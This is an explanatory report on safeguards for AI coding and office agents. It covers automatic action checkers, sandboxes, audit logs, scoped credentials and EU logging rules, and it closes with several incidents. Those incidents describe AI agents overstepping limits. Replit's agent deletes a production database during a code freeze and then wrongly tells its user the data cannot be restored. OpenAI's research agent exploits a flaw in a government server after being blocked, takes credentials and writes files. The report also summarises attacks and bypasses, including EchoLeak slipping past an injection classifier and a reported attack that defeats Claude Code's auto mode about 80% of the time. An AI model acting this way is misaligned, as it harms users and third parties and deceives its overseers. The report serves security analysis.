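Anthropic measured how often the checker blocked ordinary actions and how often it missed dangerous ones. The ordinary actions were real tool calls by the company's employees. The dangerous ones included artificial data leaks and real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

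| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more of what the checker should have stopped. In auto mode, most false alarms only make the agent try again, so they use computing power and a little time but hardly any human attention.

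The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the checker accepted this as permission to overwrite the history of the code on the server. Like "pay this month's invoices", the request didn't settle what the agent was allowed to do. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by changing the checker's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

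The company judged in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but arguably worse for people who reviewed every action carefully. It didn't yet have data on how well people review actions.

### Testers against the checker

For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew that they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. Auto mode then judged the same commands. The published totals imply these counts:

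| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed. For people who review as these testers did, keeping the prompts as a second layer would add very little safety while requiring many more clicks.

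Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's performance stayed the same. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to approve from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Fatigue also explains only a small part of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

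The testers had none of their own work at stake, so a developer guarding a live database might read more carefully than they did. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The comparison also covers only missed dangers, and the evidence that auto mode doesn't block too much comes from other data, such as the March test. Willison accepted that automatic checks are better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

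### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

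These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for instance, 10,000 sessions of each kind would have contained about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto-mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or had safer tasks. The result is consistent with the tester study but supports it only modestly.

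In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research tested the checker by planting artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the checker, the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement came mainly from giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Changes like this can improve a safeguard even when the underlying model stays the same.

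None of the Trajectory Labs injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but they were not adapted to those models. Within weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the checker blocked the command to stop it. When auto mode first appeared, Willison wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he trusted sandboxes with fixed rules more than a model's judgement.

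### What became cheaper

Auto mode replaced a large amount of human attention with a small amount of computing. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. The check uses a few extra tokens for each action it reviews, and on 7 August Anthropic stopped charging customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for those tokens. Anthropic now pays for that computing itself, which shows that it found the expense bearable but not how large the expense is. Some Enterprise customers and users of other cloud services still pay for separate checks.

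This is evidence that a capable model can greatly reduce the effort a safeguard requires from developers. The old prompts required developers to make many small decisions every day and, judging by the tester study, prevented little. Companies that adopted auto mode also submitted about 25% more code changes, according to Anthropic, although teams that were already doing more with agents may have been quicker to adopt it.

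Other parts of the security overhead have grown. In March, the checker came with just over twenty rules about what to block. The current documentation lists about 45 kinds of blocked action, many with detailed exceptions. The blocked actions include deletion commands whose target the checker can't work out and attempts to disable tests that protect a security feature. The list may have grown partly because the explanations are fuller, but somebody at Anthropic still has to write and maintain it. Because one set of rules serves every customer, the work per customer is very small.

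Customers also have to configure the checker. By default, it trusts only the project the agent is working on. Anthropic tells organisations to list their other trusted code repositories, storage areas and web domains so that the checker stops blocking routine work. Each internal system that a company opens to its agents may need another entry, which suggests that the configuration work grows roughly in proportion to the agents' access.

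The checker also acts on instructions in the user's messages. If a user writes "don't push", it blocks the agent from uploading code. But it rereads the conversation to find that instruction, which can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, so a lasting prohibition needs a written rule outside the conversation. To permit a dangerous action, the user has to name the specific target, such as the branch whose history the agent may overwrite.

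Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns auto mode off for such work and verifies each action by hand. The tester study gives some reason to doubt how well this works, though the testers faced a stream of mostly harmless prompts, while Kunsman reviews a few actions that he has singled out as dangerous.

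### Codex's automatic review

OpenAI added a similar feature to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had also been bypassing approval prompts. A sizable minority let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

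Codex relies more on the sandbox. The agent works inside it, and a reviewing model reviews only the agent's requests to act outside it. In one illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, which left three decisions for a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox and its limits are the same as under manual approval and only the reviewer of the agent's requests changes.

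In Claude Code, the sandbox and auto mode are separate settings that users can combine. Anthropic's May post describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for it. But if a user keeps the default checker and never sets up a sandbox, only the model's judgement protects the rest of the computer from the agent.

The Codex reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions. In March, Claude's checker stopped about 83% of the 52 real ones. The two tests had no cases in common, so they can't show which checker is better. Trębacz and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and understanding what the user wanted. This finding supports the view that capability improves this kind of safeguard. They warn that people and automated attackers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and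 that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### Whether cheaper checks lead to wider access

In the cost model, the total burden can rise even as each check takes less effort, if people respond by giving agents more access. The data from Claude Code offer mixed evidence on whether this happens.

The old approval prompts led people to grant too much access, because those who were tired of clicking turned the checks off or let the agent run any Python program. Auto mode restores some control for these users, and Gusto adopted it partly because fatigue was leading engineers to bypass the checks. Anthropic hasn't published how the share of sessions with no checks has changed since August, so it's unclear how many of these users have gone back to using checks.

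Vorwerck's other customers used the attention they saved to give agents more work. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents now run experiments overnight. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, whose agents connect to its customer records, support system and data warehouse. Anthropic selected these success stories, and the customers might have widened access anyway. Engineers at both companies still require approval before an agent communicates with other people on their behalf.

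Anthropic has also broadened the access it gives its own model. In May, it wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. It says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the potential damage keeps growing as capability and access increase. More experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, so they have partly replaced approving actions in advance with supervising the agent as it works.

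In the tester study, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. By that rough measure, an agent in auto mode could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. Longer runs and more parallel sessions would use up some of that margin, but Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous commands its agents attempt, so it is unclear how much remains.

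Some of the human work has also moved to the point when the agent submits its code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a goal of using as little human review time as possible without causing more incidents or reversals of bad changes. The Japanese trade publication @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* summarises their figures. Changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. On the Claude Code team, a model sorts each change by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need approval from one person and high-risk changes need it from two. Between June and September, changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. The team therefore handled more work with less human review per change and no visible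 loss of quality, at least for ordinary software faults. Reversals are a weaker measure of security, because a leaked secret or a hidden weakness may not lead to one.

When Anthropic extended its agents beyond coding, it kept more human approvals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes an agent, released as a preview in October, that watches a user's connected accounts and works while the user is away. An automatic check reviews each action, but the user must also approve payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages. The agent must ask every time it makes a payment, and it may not move money between bank accounts even with approval. Anthropic acknowledges that too many requests would teach people to tap through them, and plans to keep adjusting the balance. Fewer requests might get more careful attention, but *From Delegation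 to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who grant agents more autonomy look more closely at the actions they are still asked to approve.

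## Engineering reports and surveys on sandboxes, audit logs and separate accounts

Automatic checks decide whether an agent may take an action, but they have little control over what a program does once it is running. Companies therefore also use sandboxes and audit logs, and some give agents separate accounts with narrower access than their users'. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of leading AI developers, recommends sandboxes, least privilege and, where appropriate, audit logs. It warns that the potential damage from a failure grows directly with the permissions a user grants. It doesn't estimate what the safeguards cost, but engineers who build and run them have published some figures.

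### Starting and running a sandbox

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network. A container separates a program from others but shares the computer's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the computer. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which makes it harder to escape from. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

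*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares start-up times for several kinds of sandbox. Wang and Zheng's own tool, also called Sandlock, uses restrictions built into Linux and needs no container or virtual machine.

| Sandbox | Kernel | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Shared | 6 ms |
| Firejail or Bubblewrap | Shared | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | Its own | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute that handles programs' requests | 200 ms |
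| Docker container without administrator rights | Shared | 300 ms |

Wang and Zheng tested only Sandlock and an ordinary Docker container themselves. The container took roughly a quarter of a second to start and run a trivial command, 44 times as long as Sandlock. It also ran a database at about 76% of normal speed, while Sandlock caused no measurable slowdown. But Sandlock doesn't protect against kernel bugs, and its makers recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine.

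Start-up time matters most when every command gets a new sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would wait about eight seconds of each minute for Docker containers to start. If one sandbox stays open for the whole task, the agent waits only once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains its agents. Half of the platform's containers last longer than 17.4 minutes, and a 0.3-second start is about 0.03% of that time. The paper also reports that microVMs start more slowly than containers, the reverse of the order in the table. The two sets of start-up times may cover different steps, since booting a bare microVM is only part of preparing a working environment.

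Security controls usually slow an agent only slightly compared with the time the model takes. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), the gVisor sandbox added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, and reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer. Each model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the connection delay added at most 1%. Many users would not notice such delays. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents for which it had data could take minutes or longer to respond.

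Memory is more of a constraint for anyone who runs thousands of agents. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. At those densities, 10,000 agents would need 4 machines with containers and 13 with microVMs. A sandbox spends much of its time waiting for the model's next instruction, so the processors are mostly idle, but its files and programs stay in memory. Better memory management cut memory use by 21.2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. Companies that host agents for many customers generally accept the extra memory use in return for stronger separation, and *Tide* (2026) reports that microVMs are now their usual choice.

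All this overhead depends mainly on how many agents a company runs and for how long. For example, connecting an agent to another database doesn't make its sandbox slower to start.

### Keeping the lists up to date

A sandbox also needs rules about which files and network addresses the agent may use. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires a coding agent's sandbox to block connections to arbitrary addresses, changes to files outside the project folder, and changes to the agent's own configuration files wherever they are. The last restriction matters because configuration files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

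NVIDIA considers a universal list hard to write, because people use agents for such different jobs. It recommends four levels of rules instead:

1. The company bans access to critical files, and no user can override the ban.
2. The agent may read and change files in its project folder, except configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions allow what a particular job needs, such as reading one login key.
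4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves it.

One team can write the company-wide bans for everybody, and giving an agent a new tool barely adds to that work, but it does add exceptions. Wang and Zheng ran common programming tools in Sandlock without modifying them, but first had to give each tool access to the temporary folders it uses. Somebody also has to list every server the agent may contact, because Sandlock doesn't accept patterns that cover groups of addresses.

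Limiting an agent to approved addresses may still allow too much, because an agent allowed to contact a model provider can send data to an attacker's account with the same provider, as happened with Claude Cowork. Sandlock can apply narrower rules to individual web requests, but it needs a special certificate to read encrypted ones.

If the lists of exceptions are too short, the user has to approve whatever they leave out. NVIDIA advises against storing these approvals because a later attack could reuse them, and in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, remembered approvals made attacks more successful. But without stored approvals, a missing exception interrupts the user every time the agent needs it, so the company has to keep updating the list or accept approval fatigue.

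A sandbox can also block useful work for reasons unrelated to the lists. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own tool, passed 19 of 23 usability tests, and the other three passed 12. Some of the difference arises because two of the lower-scoring products are mainly for developers who control agents from their own software.

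The software inside the sandbox also needs maintenance, and the sandbox's design affects how much. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 102,171 different workspaces, each with a task's code and the software it depends on. The platform also had 103 frequently updated toolkits. If engineers built a toolkit into every workspace, one update would mean rebuilding all 102,171. DeepSeek instead stores toolkits and workspaces as separate layers and combines them when a sandbox starts, so an update means rebuilding only one layer. Most companies need far less variety than training does, but the same design would still save a company with 50 kinds of agent environment from rebuilding all 50 for each toolkit update.

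### Site lists for a browser agent

A fixed list of permitted addresses would defeat much of the purpose of a browser agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains how Google has the browser draw up a list for each task:

1. The planning model proposes a site that the task seems to need.
2. A separate checker, which doesn't see untrusted web content, decides whether the site is relevant.
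3. Chrome adds a relevant site to one of two sets. The agent may only read sites in the first, but may also click and type on sites in the second.
4. Chrome hides content from all other sites, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page.

For a shopping task, the agent might read recipes on one site and fill a basket on another, but it couldn't open the user's webmail. A fixed rule also requires any web address the model writes to be that of a known public page, so the model can't hide private data in the address.

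This spares users from maintaining site lists, but the browser has more to check. A second model reviews each proposed action, a classifier scans every page for injections, and each new site needs a relevance check. The amount of computing should therefore rise with the number of actions, pages and sites. The classifier runs at the same time as the planning model, which limits the delay. Parker doesn't say how much computing the checks use.

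Google's engineers still have to maintain a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent may open only with the user's confirmation. They also continually test the browser with automated attacks, and Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious flaws. The first release had only the set of sites where the agent may both read and act, because it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affected real tasks. A company that built its own browser agent would have to do much of this work for far fewer users than the billions who use Google's browser.

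### What an audit log has to record

If the office assistant pays $4,200 into the wrong account, an investigator needs to know who asked for the payment, which document the account number came from, which login the assistant used, and which rule or person allowed it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents may eventually have to produce records of "inputs, rationale, and approvals" for such investigations.

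Ordinary logs often leave out some of this. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief of the data-access software vendor Immuta, describes a log that shows only that a service account opened sensitive data. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so the entry doesn't show who authorised the access or why. The gap gets worse when one agent hands part of a job to another, because the employee who made the request may not know which systems the second agent used.

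A log of tool calls can also leave out important detail. NVIDIA explains that once an agent starts a script, the software around the agent can no longer monitor what the script does. If the script reads a hundred files, the log may contain only one line for the script. Recording each file read requires a second log at the operating-system level.

Investigators must also be able to trust the record. *Tracekit Box* compares several agent sandboxes and reports that, to its authors' knowledge, none as shipped produces a record of permitted and refused connections that an outsider can verify. The paper's own system signs each decision cryptographically, so anyone can detect a later change.

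### How logs grow, and who reads them

If every step leaves one record in each system it touches, the number of records is the number of steps times the number of systems touched per step. A task with 40 steps that each touch two systems leaves 80 records. Doubling both the steps and the systems per step raises the total to 320.

Volume can grow faster if the company records the model's full input at every step, as David C suggests companies consider doing. The input contains everything from the earlier steps, so the log stores the same text again and again. If each step adds c tokens, the log for n steps contains

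c × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per step, a 10-step task fills 55,000 tokens and a 100-step task 5.05 million, about 92 times as much. Storing only the new text at each step reduces these to 10,000 and 100,000.

Even the wasteful method needs little storage. At four bytes per token, a company that ran 1,000 of the 100-step tasks a day would accumulate about 3.6 terabytes in 180 days, which would fit on a single hard drive. Storing only the new text would take about 72 gigabytes. Connecting and protecting the logs is harder than storing them. A task that uses five systems leaves entries in five places, perhaps in five formats, and somebody has to make sure they all carry the same task number.

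Chrome shows users a log of the agent's steps as it works, so they can stop the agent. A security team is more likely to read logs after an alarm, perhaps using a model to sort the entries. But Scott points out that a security chief often doesn't know whether a dataset is appropriate for a business task, while the people responsible for the data do. As an agent gains access to more departments, more people may have to help judge what it did. The Frontier Model Forum adds that monitoring methods designed for human actions may not suit long jobs with several agents, and that new methods will have to protect users' privacy.

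### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after sale. The law prescribes specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Developers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

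The provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the legal text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page contains the user's. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, so compliance requires staff time as well as storage. Banks and other financial institutions can keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

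None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. According to the regulation, delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight bodies had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

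The law classifies systems mainly by their use, not by how much access they have. An agent that only reads job applications and ranks the candidates could need these logs, while a coding agent with shell access might not. Broader access therefore doesn't necessarily add legal logging requirements, although it can bring an agent into a regulated use.

### Separate accounts and short-lived credentials

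An agent that uses its owner's login can do everything the owner can. Scott thinks agents should count as less trusted than the people they work for and should lose their access when a job ends. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what each task needs, ideally through a broker, a separate service that issues them. For the invoice task, this might work as follows:

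1. The assistant asks the broker for permission to read the invoices folder.
2. The broker checks the company's rules and issues a token that works only for that folder and only for 15 minutes.
3. The assistant reads the invoices.
4. The token expires, so anyone who steals it later can't use it.

*Tracekit Box* goes further by keeping credentials outside the sandbox while letting the agent use them. A hijacked agent then can't copy a credential, but it can misuse the access until somebody revokes it.

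A broker makes large deployments easier to run. If 10 agents each need an account on 8 systems, the company has 80 accounts to manage, and doubling the number of agents and systems raises that to 320. With a broker, each agent and each system needs one connection, so the total rises only from 18 to 36. But somebody still has to decide which agents may use which systems, which can take up to 80 decisions before the expansion and 320 after it. At Immuta, employees' agents go through a review before publication, and every new integration needs approval.

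Short-lived access is awkward for repeated jobs. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If its permissions end with each task, the user has to grant them again every day. The company could renew them automatically, but then the agent would have almost permanent access.

The usual login standards don't fit agents well either. The Frontier Model Forum explains that OAuth and similar systems assume a predictable application acting for one identified person or machine. An agent may work for several employees with different permissions, and may start other agents. DeepSeek handles a similar problem on its own platform with nested projects. An agent can create a project inside its own and pass on permissions and computing quotas, but never more than it has, and this rule covers every hand-off, however many agents there are.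 DeepSeek uses the rule to manage sandboxes, and a company would need something similar in each business system its agents use.

### Older systems with all-or-nothing access

Many older business systems can't issue narrow permissions. An accounting program might have a single login that can read invoices, edit supplier records and make payments. The company can keep the agent out, accept the risk, or build a small program, called a wrapper, that holds the full login and lets the agent perform only a few safe operations.

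A wrapper gives the agent narrow access without replacing the old system, but somebody has to write it, test it and extend it whenever the agent needs another operation. This work grows with the number of old systems and the variety of tasks. A capable model can write most of the code, but somebody who knows the old system has to confirm that the operations are safe.

Pan and colleagues found that this difficulty limits real deployments. In 5 of their 20 case studies, connecting agents to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements reduced what the agents could do or where the company could use them. One of the five companies used wrappers to hide the details of its production systems, and another gave its agent the same role-based permissions as the user. Some companies' security policies banned certain outside software libraries, so their engineers had to build their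 own equivalents.

### What surveys of firms report

Pan and colleagues' study is one of the more detailed academic sources on agents in use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or a pilot phase, and not everyone answered every question.

When asked about their top priority in development, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The interviewed teams also put correct results ahead of security. Few of these teams appear to have seen security as the main obstacle.

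The deployed agents were tightly restricted. Of the surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that investigated faults in live systems could only read data and write bug reports for engineers. Other teams let agents make changes in a sandbox, where fixed rules checked the results before they reached production. About half of the surveyed systems (52%) served a company's own employees, who can spot mistakes more easily, and the mistakes they miss do less harm.

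Agents often had much broader permission to read data than to act. In the survey, 69% of systems retrieved confidential data. Some interviewed teams addressed privacy partly through contracts that barred model providers from training on this data. Such contracts don't prevent prompt injection, so these agents still depended on limits on what they could change or send.

The results describe the more successful part of the market in late 2025. A company that abandoned an agent because it failed a security review would not be among the 86 systems. Respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events. Many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and they may have loosened their step limits since then because today's models are much more reliable.

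Vendor surveys tend to emphasise security more. Proofpoint reports that 76% of the organisations it surveyed were piloting or rolling out agents and 42% had had a confirmed or suspected AI-related incident. Proofpoint sells email and data security products and benefits if companies worry about such incidents, so its wording deserves a close look. A "suspected" incident may turn out to be nothing, and an "AI-related" one may not involve an agent. The figures also don't show whether organisations that gave agents wider access had more incidents.

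### Why a stated barrier is not a cost

Suppose two firms answer a survey about obstacles to using agents. The first gives its agent read-only access to one database, finishes the security work in two days and reports that security is no obstacle. The second wants an agent that can change records in ten systems, spends six months on accounts, wrappers and reviews, and names security as its main barrier. The second firm did more security work, but the survey doesn't show whether that was because of its agent's wider access, its older systems or a slower legal department.

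The first firm's answer is also incomplete. Its employees still enter by hand every change that the agent isn't allowed to make, but the firm may see this as ordinary office work rather than useful work the agent was blocked from doing. A survey can therefore understate the security burden of narrow access when much of that burden has moved to employees.

An obstacle can also rise in a ranking because another has fallen. If models become more reliable, fewer firms will name reliability as their main problem and more may name security, even if security takes as many hours as before. A higher percentage of firms naming security in next year's survey would therefore not show that safeguards had come to take more time.

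Spending figures come closer to measuring cost, but they are incomplete. A security budget covers products and specialists' salaries, but usually leaves out the tasks that agents can't finish and the time other employees spend on approvals. As in the cost model, a rising budget is also hard to interpret unless the level of protection has stayed the same.

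## Incidents in which agents had broad access, and what was done afterwards

Companies often explain what went wrong and what they changed after a public failure, but they rarely do so for routine security work. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have well-documented repairs: a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, the accidental deletion of a database by Replit's coding agent, a break-in at an Australian government website by an OpenAI research agent, and an escape from one of OpenAI's sandboxes.

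### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails, documents and other data in Microsoft's office services. In January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), the firm Aim Security found a flaw that let an outsider make the assistant leak this data. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. The outsider only had to send the victim one email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

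Microsoft's Copilot had access to private data, read untrusted content and could send data out, which are the three parts of the lethal trifecta. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison described the EchoLeak attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack, but Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker's email could get past both a classifier that looks for prompt injections and a safeguard that removes links.

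Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 reflects potential rather than actual harm. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* notes that the standard settings were vulnerable, so a company could be at risk without making a mistake of its own.

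Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install, according to Information Security Buzz. The fix came about four months after the first report, but that delay does not show how much work was involved. It may have taken a few engineers a week or a large team the whole period.

Taking away Copilot's access to internal documents would have prevented the leak, but also removed much of the reason to buy it. Hiding outsiders' emails from it would have been less drastic, though workers often want help with those emails. Blocking connections to unknown servers seems to limit the assistant least, because it seldom needs them to answer questions about internal files.

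A newer model with better robustness training would probably have ignored the email more often. But an attacker can send the same email to many companies, so even a very low success rate would produce some leaks. Microsoft would therefore have good reason to block the route by which data could leave, even with a much better model.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a service for building and running software. The agent could change both his program and his production database, which held live data. It deleted the database during a code freeze, when Lemkin had said that nothing should change.

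The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation is poor evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin said that Replit's built-in rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Either way, he got the data back and mainly lost time. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still in the backups.

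Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July, two days after Lemkin's posts about the deletion. The Stack quotes him as saying that staff worked over the weekend and started rolling out automatic separation between development and production databases. Replit also improved its rollback system and began building a planning-only mode to let users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. According to NDTV, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause.

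Separate test and live databases would almost certainly have prevented the loss with little extra work. Programmers routinely test changes on a copy, and Replit could start introducing the separation within days. Somebody will always have to keep the copy's structure in line with the live database and move each finished change across. If the agent also handles payments and customer emails, it needs test versions of those services too. The work should therefore grow with the number of live systems the agent can change, while a new tool that works only on the test copy adds almost nothing.

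A more capable model might well have respected the freeze. The best models in Yang and colleagues' tests seldom used more privilege than they needed. But Google's Gemini CLI also deleted a user's files at around the same time, according to the blogger Jack Vanlightly. Removing an agent's access to the live database protects the data whichever model the agent uses.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental research agent without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the agent to use published statistics. OpenAI never gave it permission to enter the private part of an Australian government server.

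The agent could reach public websites and send them its own requests. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal blocked some requests, the agent found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without an account. It retrieved aggregate statistics, internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

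Safeguards failed on both sides. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI took almost two months to notice it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

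| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team begins to assess the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out |

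OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company recorded it. Although the logs were available, OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By 28 September, when it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it had concluded that the model did retrieve some.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but the response took a lot of work. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff investigated overnight and worked with penetration testers, specialists who look for weaknesses by attacking a system. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. Australian public servants did this work because of another organisation's agent, so a cost model that counts only the security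 work of the company running the agent would leave it out.

Narrower access, such as a tool that only opened published pages, would probably have prevented the breach. Such a tool would also have blocked some harmless research, because official statistics often come from interactive tables. In the same review, OpenAI found that its agents had queried chart data directly from the Institute of Health and Welfare. The material they downloaded appears to have been public.

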